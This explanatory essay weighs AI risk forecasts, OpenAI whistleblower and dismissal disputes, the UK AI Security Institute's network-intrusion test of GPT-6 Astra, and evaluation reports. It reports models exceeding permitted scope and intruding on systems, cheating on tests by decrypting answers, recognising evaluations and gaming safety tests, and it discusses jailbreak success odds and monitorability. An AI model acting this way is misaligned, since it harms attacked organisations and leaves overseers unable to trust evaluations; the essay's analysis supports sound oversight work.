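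The format probably contributed too. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, participants describe hasty notes, mostly anonymous teammates and waits of more than a week for a reply. One commenter gives dropout rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. Another points out that 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. That movement has long treated AI as a leading threat to humanity, so the experts' higher estimate may partly reflect who agreed to spend months debating existential risks.

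After the tournament, the Institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AI that can cheaply replace human labour) would arrive by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the specialists' from 2% to 6%. Most of the disagreement remained. The two groups disagreed mainly about what such AI would do and whether people could stop it, and much less about whether anyone would build it.

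*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the Institute later brought together 22 people with strongly opposed views. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The Institute chose these groups for their disagreement, so the gap does not show how far apart experts typically are.

### Whose forecasts came true

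By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the probabilities each group had assigned to AI's actual achievements.

| What AI achieved | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
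| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the specialists. Dividing the specialists' probability by the superforecasters' gives a likelihood ratio between 2 and 4 for each row. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, but the results are not independent, because the rapid improvement of language models drove all four. They are therefore evidence that the specialists understood AI progress better, but much weaker evidence than 65 to 1.

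Over all the settled questions, specialists and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. On climate technology, specialists were further from the truth. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Specialists may simply expect too much change in their own fields, which would have made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on hydrogen. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

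The Institute now runs a monthly panel of computer scientists, economists, other experts and superforecasters. Its white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), covers 339 experts, who gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would help solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. One of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved about a year later.

AI also reached or came close to other levels the panel had forecast sooner than expected. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best model to score 14% on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader noted that this meant solving 5 of 15 problems, and that earlier models had already solved 3 between them,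 so the jump was smaller than it looks. In spring 2026 the median expert expected that by the end of the year AI could complete, 80% of the time, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

Forecasters do not always underestimate AI progress. In a separate exercise, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* judges the median forecasts good on most tests, including very hard mathematics, where the median forecast was 40% and the best model scored 40.7%. The exception was a hacking test, where forecasters underestimated performance by 20 percentage points. This error matters because the incidents of 2026 involved break-ins.

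The panel's newest figures on catastrophe come from a survey that closed on 10 June 2026, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The median expert gives a 2% chance that an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than 10% of people by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. The chances by 2030 are 0.08% and 1%. "Rapid" here means that by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

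Combining the two figures would require a probability of rapid progress, which the panel has not directly given. The Institute once reported 23% for a rapid scenario by 2030 but had to correct it, as the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP* shows. The question had asked what share of panellists would later say that the world most resembled that scenario, so the 23% was a prediction about their opinions.

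Many of these experts are hopeful as well as worried. In the spring survey, 57.5% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, as did 69.8% of superforecasters. People who dismiss extinction can still expect serious accidents. Superforecasters gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The experts gave 62% and the public 35%.

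### Why short-run accuracy says little about extinction

A forecaster who correctly predicts how fast AI improves can still be wrong about all the later steps that would lead to human extinction. Very capable systems would have to act against people's intentions, people would have to fail to stop them, and the resulting disaster would have to kill everyone. A score on a mathematics test is mostly evidence of how soon such systems will arrive.

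The tournament's follow-up questions give a rough idea of how much the superforecasters' failure on AI benchmarks should change their estimate of extinction risk. If that failure persuaded them that artificial general intelligence was certain by 2070, then by their own answers they should raise the estimate from 0.225% to 1%. That is more than four times as high, but still well below the specialists' figure.

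The Institute also found correlations close to zero between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about long-run risk. With only 38 settled questions, it could have missed a weak link, but nobody can currently say whether better forecasters are more or less worried.

Waiting will not help much either. The specialists gave a 0.02% chance of extinction by 2030 and the superforecasters 0.0001%, so humanity's survival to 2030 would barely favor one view over the other (a likelihood ratio of about 0.9998). Even someone who gave a 10% chance of extinction within a decade would lose little credibility if humanity survived, having given survival a 90% chance. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock acknowledge in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that forecasting tournaments fit this subject badly, because feedback is slow and good short-run indicators of long-run outcomes are hard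 to find.

Better forecasters would not remove the difficulty, because extinction is an extremely unusual forecasting question. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that researchers still need to learn how quickly this skill fades on unusual ones.

### False alarms and warnings that came true

In the GPT-2 case that Sharp cites, OpenAI held back the full model in February 2019 because it feared people would use its fairly fluent text for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released the full model that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse, and no disaster followed. The warning about GPT-2 was exaggerated, but it concerned misuse of a text generator, so it is poor evidence about whether the same researchers are wrong about losing control of far more capable systems.

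Other warnings have proved more accurate. In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), Amodei, Christiano and others described how a system might find ways to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Ten years later, Mills's sources blamed the behaviour of the companies' strongest models on training that rewards cheating on tests. Hendrix (2026) notes in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* that agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all intruded on other organisations' systems within several months.

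Anyone can make the people who gave warnings look foolish or prescient by choosing from such examples. Calculating a base rate (the proportion of warnings that come true) requires a list of all the warnings from some period, compiled without regard to how they turned out. The warnings must also be specific enough to score. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", which can't be scored because it gives no probability or date.

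The website AI Forecast Ledger (2026) grades predictions against dated evidence, but it selects the most prominent ones. By September 2026 it had settled five of its eleven predictions, and only one had come true. Even if those five were a random sample, they would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 72%. The four misses were mostly claims that AI would succeed at something by a deadline, such as Elon Musk's claim that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, so they are little evidence of how accurate warnings of harm are. The one success was the Olympiad gold medal, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

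### Goldman's tests for choosing between experts

In "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman considers how a layperson can decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust. He suggests looking at their arguments, how many other experts agree with each, what independent judges think of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records. Some of these tests overlap with the five questions one can ask about Coxon, but Goldman's are for comparing two sides.

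A layperson who cannot check an expert's premises can still notice whether the expert answers objections, and here the record is mixed. The worried side has not explained in detail how AI would kill people in remote places. The sceptics rely on humans noticing and fighting back, which is harder to count on if the AI can hide what it is doing. Well-informed people argued for four months without either side winning, so a layperson has reason to be suspicious of anyone who finds the matter obvious.

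The number of experts who share a view is weaker evidence when their opinions aren't independent. In Goldman's example, a guru's followers believe whatever he says, so their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds no evidence beyond his own opinion. AI safety specialists are less deferential than that, but their opinions aren't independent either. The respondents to Grace's survey who had barely thought about the subject are more independent but know less about it, so it is hard to find a large group of experts who are both well informed and independent.

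Credentials do not settle the matter, since Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning yet disagree about the danger. The award does not show that they can predict AI's effects on society, and the Ledger lists Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete as a miss. Superforecasters have a proven record, but mostly over short periods and on more familiar subjects.

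Outsiders have fewer financial conflicts of interest than insiders. Most of Grace's respondents had no AI company to promote, and superforecasters have no obvious financial reason to play down the risk of extinction. Both groups may still have other biases, such as a liking for dramatic ideas or a habit of predicting that little will change.

Goldman thinks track records may be the layperson's best evidence. Someone who knows no astronomy cannot judge an eclipse prediction in advance, but can look up on the day and see whether it was right. Track records favour the specialists on the speed of AI progress, but they cannot show who is right about extinction, because there is no day on which a layperson could check that prediction.

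Someone who can't decide between the tournament's superforecasters (0.38%) and AI specialists (3%) can average their forecasts, which gives a 1.7% chance of extinction by 2100. Someone who is 90% confident that the superforecasters are right should still arrive at about 0.64%. Almost half of that comes from the small chance that the specialists are right, so thinking the superforecasters are probably right is not enough to dismiss the risk.

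## OpenAI staff who made checkable complaints, 2024 to 2026

Several people who left OpenAI between 2024 and 2026 complained about things that someone with the right records could check, such as whether a company gave a team the computers it had promised. A complaint is checkable if it names something that happened, or failed to happen, in enough detail that a document could prove it false. A prediction that AI will cause human extinction can't be checked this way. A checkable complaint also requires less trust than a warning like Coxon's, because a listener who has the document hardly needs to know whether the speaker was sincere, well qualified or independent of colleagues.

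Most real complaints mix facts with fears and opinions, so an outsider has to pick the facts out.

### The promise of 20% of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI created a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Computing power, or compute, means time on the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Product teams need the same chips, so keeping the promise could have left them with less compute. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team that month.

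Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) quotes the thread in which Leike explained his resignation. Much of the thread is opinion, such as his view that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", but he also wrote that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". The pledge made this a serious complaint by giving outsiders a figure to compare with what the team received. Without the pledge, it would have been a weak complaint, since nearly every AI researcher wants more chips.

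*Fortune* reported in 2024 that the team never got the computing power it was promised. According to a summary by Tech Brew, *The New Yorker* reported in 2026 that the team got around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

Whether 1% to 2% broke the promise depends partly on which total the percentages refer to. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute when it made the pledge and 300 by the following spring (both numbers are invented). It then owed the team 20 units. If the team got 1% to 2% of the later 300, it received 3 to 6 units, or 15% to 30% of what OpenAI had promised. If the percentages refer to the original 100, it received 5% to 10% of the promised amount. OpenAI's best defence would be that it had four years to deliver and planned to provide most of the compute later, but nobody can test that defence because OpenAI closed the team after about ten months.

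In a July 2024 letter, Senator Brian Schatz and several colleagues asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge, arguing that the public must be able to trust the company's "fidelity to its public promises". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied publicly that it was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company". This differs from the original pledge because safety efforts across a whole company could include the filters that stop ChatGPT from giving offensive answers, so OpenAI could get closer to 20% by relabelling work it was already doing.

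A compute allocation log lists which team ran jobs on which chips, when and for how long. An auditor with one from OpenAI could add up the Superalignment team's share fairly quickly and determine whether the team received the compute it was pledged. OpenAI has not published such a log, and no outsider has publicly reported seeing one. More than three years after the pledge, the public evidence about it is still what people told journalists.

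Miles Brundage advised OpenAI on its readiness for highly capable AI. When he left in October 2024, he wrote that companies find it hard to make credible commitments about safety or to verify one another's safety levels, and that this encourages them to cut corners (quoted in Fortune, 2024). A rival that can't tell whether OpenAI spends a fifth of its compute on safety has less reason to spend that much itself.

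### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

Many people who left OpenAI in those years risked losing equity if they criticised it. The Decoder relayed reporting by Vox that exit agreements put shares potentially worth millions at risk. OpenAI paid staff partly in equity, which vested over time. When employees left, the company presented them with an agreement that banned them for life from disparaging it and also barred them from mentioning the ban. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose vested equity, which was in effect pay they had already earned.

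OpenAI did not dispute that the clauses existed, but said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. That may well be true, but the threat of losing equity could work without being carried out.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 and refused to sign. He told *The New York Times* that his vested equity was worth about $1.7 million, the vast majority of his net worth, and that he was prepared to lose all of it. Coxon later gave up only unvested shares.

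After Vox published its report in May 2024, OpenAI reversed its policy. It told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity whether or not they had signed, released most of them from the ban on criticism and removed the clause from its exit paperwork. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. Kokotajlo therefore seems to have kept the equity he risked by refusing to sign, though he could not have known at the time that he would. OpenAI still had some influence over former staff after the change, because people can usually sell shares in a private company only with its cooperation.

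An article in Lawfare argues that departures like his and Leike's are themselves a warning sign, because people who really believed AI risk was the most important problem in the world would have given up perhaps their best chance to work on it only if OpenAI had clearly abandoned its commitment to safety work. The article also considers other explanations, including that the people who left did not believe in the risk, or that OpenAI had privately concluded it would never build anything dangerous enough to need the team.

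The argument is reasonable but overstated. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks and continued the same research, so he gave up less of his chance to help than the argument implies. People also leave after losing a power struggle, and OpenAI had been through one in November 2023, when its board briefly removed Altman. The departures are decent evidence that these researchers had lost faith in OpenAI, but much weaker evidence of how dangerous AI is.

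Kokotajlo's specific complaints are more useful. In August 2024 he told Fortune (2024) that the number of people at OpenAI working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had fallen from about 30 to about 16. Staff lists could confirm or refute this if someone first decided which jobs count as safety work.

He also told *The New York Times* that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India without waiting for approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft at first denied that the test had involved GPT-4, but after looking again it confirmed that it had used an early version and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand. This confirmed Kokotajlo's claim even for people who thought he was far too worried about superintelligence.

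On 23 August 2024, Kokotajlo and William Saunders, another former OpenAI employee, wrote to California's governor and legislative leaders in support of an AI safety bill. Their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024) warns that companies racing to build artificial general intelligence may create systems that enable unprecedented cyberattacks or help people make biological weapons. No document inside OpenAI could have confirmed those warnings in 2024, though they may be right, and the cyberattacks look less hypothetical now.

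In June 2024, Kokotajlo, Saunders and 11 other current and former employees of AI companies, nearly all from OpenAI, published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Several signed anonymously. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

1. Not to enforce any agreement that bans criticism of the company over risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested equity.
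2. To give staff an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. To let staff discuss risks openly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Not to retaliate against staff who make confidential information about risks public after other routes have failed.

The fourth request is the most contentious and the most important for checkable complaints. The details an outsider would need to check a complaint are usually confidential, so an employee who follows the rules can often make only a vague complaint in public. Forlini's objection that Coxon produced no emails or screenshots therefore seems a little unfair, since producing them could have exposed him to a lawsuit, whether or not the law would have protected him in the end.

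### Why OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026

In April 2024, OpenAI fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said the supposed leak was a safety document he had shared with outside researchers for feedback, after removing anything sensitive.

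On 1 October 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the company's first explanation, that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". OpenAI also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. It did not say what the violations were or link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face intrusion.

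All three had worked on monitoring OpenAI's models. Korbak and Balesni studied monitorability, or how well people can tell what a model is doing by reading the reasoning it writes as it works. Both helped OpenAI investigate the Hugging Face intrusion, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate independently. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

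A week after the news broke, they published a four-page letter to three of OpenAI's oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, each answer a different allegation:

- Korbak writes that he made every effort to follow OpenAI's policies as they stood, at a time when the company was still developing its rules for an unprecedented investigation. On X he added that OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
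- Balesni was trying to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable, which meant talking to people outside OpenAI. He says that he checked in with his managers, removed sensitive details before sharing documents and understood that senior people supported the work.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says that she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, that IT failed to do so, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message she told the executive within minutes.

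They also deny leaking to *The Information*, which had reported on 1 September that OpenAI was using model designs that were harder to monitor. They say they had no motive, because the article damaged their own efforts to limit such designs across the industry. Another rumour was that one of them had shared a memo addressed to the board. They say nobody at OpenAI had ever raised it with them.

Balesni went further in a post on X, writing that he believed OpenAI had fired them for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), which carries the Associated Press report, quotes the post.

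OpenAI replied the next day that its investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) reports that the company claimed the breach of trust went beyond what the three had disclosed. OpenAI denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It said it was deeply sad about the outcome, praised the researchers' willingness to challenge ideas, and agreed that keeping models monitorable would take an industry-wide commitment.

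### What would decide between the two accounts

OpenAI's reluctance to give details is weak evidence either way. Employers rarely publish their reasons for a dismissal, good or bad, because they worry about lawsuits and former employees' privacy. The researchers' account is more specific, which makes it riskier for them. If Wang had never asked IT to remove her access, for example, OpenAI could embarrass her by saying so. But people explaining their own dismissal choose which facts to include, and OpenAI says the researchers left some out.

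The two accounts are also less contradictory than they sound. OpenAI could have fired Korbak for the way he passed information to METR, believed that the firing had nothing to do with his views on safety, and still made his colleagues afraid to talk to METR. The factual disputes are narrower, and records could settle most of them.

| Disputed point | Records that could test it | Who probably has them |
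|---|---|---|
| Whether Korbak broke a rule in his dealings with METR | His messages to METR, and each dated version of OpenAI's rules for working with outside investigators | OpenAI; METR should have copies of the messages |
| Whether Balesni shared sensitive material without approval | The documents he sent out, and his messages to managers and board members | OpenAI and the recipients |
| Whether Wang misused her access to the executive's email | The permission log for the mailbox, her requests to IT, and the times at which she opened and reported the message | OpenAI |
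| Whether OpenAI treated these three more harshly than others | Its decisions on similar breaches by staff in other teams | OpenAI |

The dated versions of OpenAI's rules probably matter most. OpenAI says its policies were clear, but the researchers say the company was still writing the ones that applied to the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI's account becomes much more believable if a written rule in force that summer prohibited what Korbak did, and Korbak's becomes much more believable if OpenAI wrote the rule afterwards.

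The comparison with other teams would help to explain why OpenAI dismissed three colleagues at about the same time for what seem, from their replies, to be three unrelated breaches. The company may have been looking for the source of a leak, searched the messages of the people it suspected and found unrelated violations. This is only a guess, but a thorough search of almost anybody's messages might turn up some breach. In that case, OpenAI could be telling the truth about the violations, and the researchers could also be right that their safety work made them suspects.

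In their letter, the three also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or restricting METR's access, a prediction that outsiders can already check. In November, OpenAI announced that METR would be one of four organisations with assessors embedded in the company. That counts against the idea that OpenAI fired Korbak to get rid of METR. It is still compatible with OpenAI wanting tighter control over what staff tell METR, and METR's own assessors would be the outsiders best placed to notice that.

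The bodies the researchers addressed their letter to could examine all of this privately and publish a conclusion with reasons. The precedent is discouraging because, according to Tech Brew, the independent investigation into the allegations behind Altman's brief removal in 2023 did not produce a written report.

### David Robinson's departure

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI at about the same time and explained why in an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October. After three and a half years, he was among the company's longest-serving employees. According to Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026), he had led transparency work on its safety team. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) credits him with the safety reports for 12 launches. *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is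 Broken'* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of a TechCrunch article, notes that TechCrunch did not report any connection between his resignation and the three dismissals.

Robinson mainly argues that OpenAI works by trial and error. It releases systems, looks for problems and improves its safeguards, an approach he thinks "guarantees periodic failures" that grow as the systems become more capable. He also complains that OpenAI rushes from one launch to the next with too little care, and he wants AI companies to operate with the rigour of nuclear power plants. OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

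Few people could know more than Robinson about whether OpenAI rushes its safety testing, so his opinion deserves more weight than most. His claim that the "culture is broken" is hard to check. So is OpenAI's reply, because a company can strengthen its practices every month and still fall further behind what its models can do. The complaint about haste could be checked against OpenAI's records of when, for each of the 12 launches, the safety tests began, the results arrived and the company fixed the release date. If OpenAI repeatedly chose the date first and cut tests short to meet it, those records would support Robinson's complaint in a way that his essay alone cannot.

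### What silence is worth when speaking is costly

People sometimes defend an AI company by pointing out that most of its staff have not complained. How much this silence is worth depends on what a complaint would cost them. Suppose that, if a company has a serious hidden problem, ten employees know about it, and each independently has a chance *s* of speaking out. The likelihood ratio of silence is then:

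P(silence, if there is a problem) / P(silence, if there is not) = (1 − *s*)^10

If speaking carries little risk and *s* is 30%, the ratio is about 0.03, so silence is strong evidence that nothing is wrong. If exit agreements or dismissals cut *s* to 2%, the ratio rises to about 0.82, and silence is almost useless as evidence.

The penalty's effect on complaints depends on whom it deters. Some people would complain even if there were no hidden problem. In the table, the chance that at least one of them does so is 10% when speaking carries little penalty. A larger penalty might cut this to 2%, or it might leave it at 10%, because the most alarmed people are also the most willing to accept the penalty. All these numbers are illustrative, and the outsider starts with a 50% belief that there is a hidden problem.

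| Situation | Belief after at least one complaint | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking is cheap | 91% | 3% |
| A penalty deters everyone | 91% | 45% |
| A penalty deters everyone except the most alarmed | 73% | 45% |

OpenAI's recent history is probably closest to the last row. Someone prepared to lose most of his wealth, as Kokotajlo was, is unlikely to have typical views about AI risk. Korbak, Wang and Balesni published their letter only after OpenAI had fired them, when they had less to lose. By their count, 394 OpenAI employees had signed "Pacing the Frontier", but signing it carried little risk because OpenAI had endorsed it. The lack of a similar list behind the three researchers' letter doesn't show that their colleagues think they are wrong.

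Whether a speaker is typical matters much less when the complaint can be checked. Kokotajlo may have been unusually alarmed by OpenAI standards, but Microsoft eventually confirmed the test in India, and that confirmation would be equally good evidence if a less worried colleague had raised the matter.

The researchers' claim that their dismissal frightened colleagues is partly checkable too. OpenAI could publish how many safety concerns staff raised through internal channels each month in 2026, and how often they contacted outside evaluators. A sharp fall after 1 October would support the claim, unless the company had fixed many of the underlying problems that month. An anonymous survey could help distinguish these explanations, if employees trusted that it was anonymous.

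## The UK AI Security Institute's tests of GPT-6 Astra and the limits of evaluation reports

Outsiders can check some safety claims without relying on employees by testing the model themselves. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published results from testing three OpenAI models. Each model had to break into Zero Energy, a simulated network for an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

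### The simulated network and the test conditions

The Institute spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Institute worked with a security firm, SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier simulation, in which the Institute had deliberately left a weak route. The Institute planted no weak route in Zero Energy, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the simulation to remain unbeaten for much longer.

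| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Headlines used GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some coverage set those five hours against the five months of building. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) objects that this compares passing a test with making one, and gives a full account of the conditions:

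- The Institute switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking. The result therefore shows what the models can do, and not what a member of the public could get them to do.
- The network had automated security controls, but no security staff were watching it. The test says nothing about whether the models could avoid detection or do lasting damage.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the Institute intended. They had no login details, but they were in roughly the position of an attacker who already has a foothold.
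- The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which meant fewer ways in but also less to search.

The Institute calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" because it thinks the models can probably do more than Zero Energy required.

### Why the result supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating

"Critical" is the highest level of danger in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. A model reaches this level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems without human help. It also reaches this level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, from beginning to end, when given only a general goal.

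In August 2026, OpenAI said that Astra's early test results were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the company delayed the release. By November, OpenAI had launched GPT-6.2 Astra with a Critical rating.

The Institute's test is relevant to the second route to the rating. The target was hardened, and the models received only a general goal. They had to find their own way in because nobody had planted one. The test fits the words "from beginning to end" least well, because the setup error let the models skip part of the first stage of an attack. In the next version, the Institute plans to test starting from outside and starting with a foothold separately. For now, its result strongly supports the rating, though a sceptic could reasonably wait for the results of the test that starts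 from outside.

The test also makes it hard to dismiss the Critical rating as the "fear marketing" that critics suspected in September. OpenAI might gain customers by exaggerating its models' power, but the Institute ran the attacks itself. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also supports the rating. In tests that the security company ran with OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

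### Capability, propensity and safeguards

The Institute told the models to attack, so Zero Energy measured their capability (what they can do) and not their propensity (what they tend to do). GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes out of 12 don't show whether it would ever attack a network without being asked.

OpenAI makes a separate claim about propensity, describing GPT-6 Astra as "better aligned" than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at respecting security boundaries and staying within the scope of its permission. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Gooding's post on a security firm's blog, reports that independent tests found the model exceeding its permitted scope. Both could be true, since GPT-6 Astra may exceed its scope less often than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

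Safeguards determine how much of a model's capability a malicious user can reach. OpenAI tested the models with attempts to trick them into giving forbidden hacking help, and found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. That is a large improvement, but with a 91.5% refusal rate, someone who could make 20 independent attempts would still have an 83% chance of getting at least one answer. OpenAI also makes the model more cautious with accounts it considers high-risk, which should make repeated attempts harder.

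A successful test of capability is much easier to interpret than a failed one. A model that breaks into the network once has shown that it can do so under those conditions, but one that fails may lack the ability or may have had too little time, the wrong tools or poor instructions. Thesis9 notes the Institute's caveat that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompting.

Repetition helps less than one might expect. Take a model that would succeed in only 5% of attempts:

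P(it fails 12 times out of 12) = 0.95^12 ≈ 54%

P(it succeeds at least once in 100 attempts) = 1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99%

The testers would probably see every attempt fail, but an attacker who kept trying would almost certainly get in. At $168 an attempt, 100 attempts would cost about $17,000, which a criminal gang could easily afford.

### Whether companies explain why their results imply safety

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Zach Stein-Perlman (2025) makes two complaints about the reports of that time, one being that the testing was weak. When outside researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better methods, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind raised its model's score on a test of AI research from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by recalculating it to allow several attempts. Stein-Perlman accepts that Meta's model was not dangerous,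 but objects that Meta's tests could not have shown this.

He also complained that companies published scores and then declared their models safe without explaining how the scores supported that conclusion. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. Its o3 model matched or substantially beat human experts on three of the company's four biology tests. OpenAI did not explain how it had decided that o3 was still below that threshold, or what score would have changed its mind. It also did not say what hacking score would indicate danger, though one of its systems scored 70% on professional-level challenges.

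If a company would have declared its model safe whether it scored 50%, 70% or 90%, the declaration adds no information beyond the score. One reader defended the companies' high thresholds by arguing that existing tests made models look more useful than they were, because the tests did not require long memory or continuous learning. That may be a good reason to discount a high score, but a company that relies on it should write it down so that others can notice when it stops being true.

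OpenAI's 2026 statements about Astra answer part of this critique. The company accepts that the model's hacking ability is dangerous, so it no longer has to explain why high scores are harmless. It now bases its case for release on safeguards, a change Stein-Perlman had noticed among AI companies by August 2025. But a reader can still ask what score, if not 91.5%, would have stopped the release, as he asked about the biology scores.

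As companies concede that their models have dangerous abilities, it matters more whether the models tend to misuse them. Tests of that tendency have a problem that Zero Energy mostly avoided.

### How well models recognise tests, and whether it matters

A model that recognises a test can hide a bad tendency by behaving well, but it can't fake the ability to break into a network. Recognising a test can still distort capability scores, because the model may deliberately underperform or cheat. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. Zero Energy was less vulnerable to this kind of cheating because the models had no internet access and there was no planted solution to look up.

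*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can distinguish tests from real use. It showed the models 746 transcripts of both kinds and asked about each in several ways. The main measure is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the American level within months.

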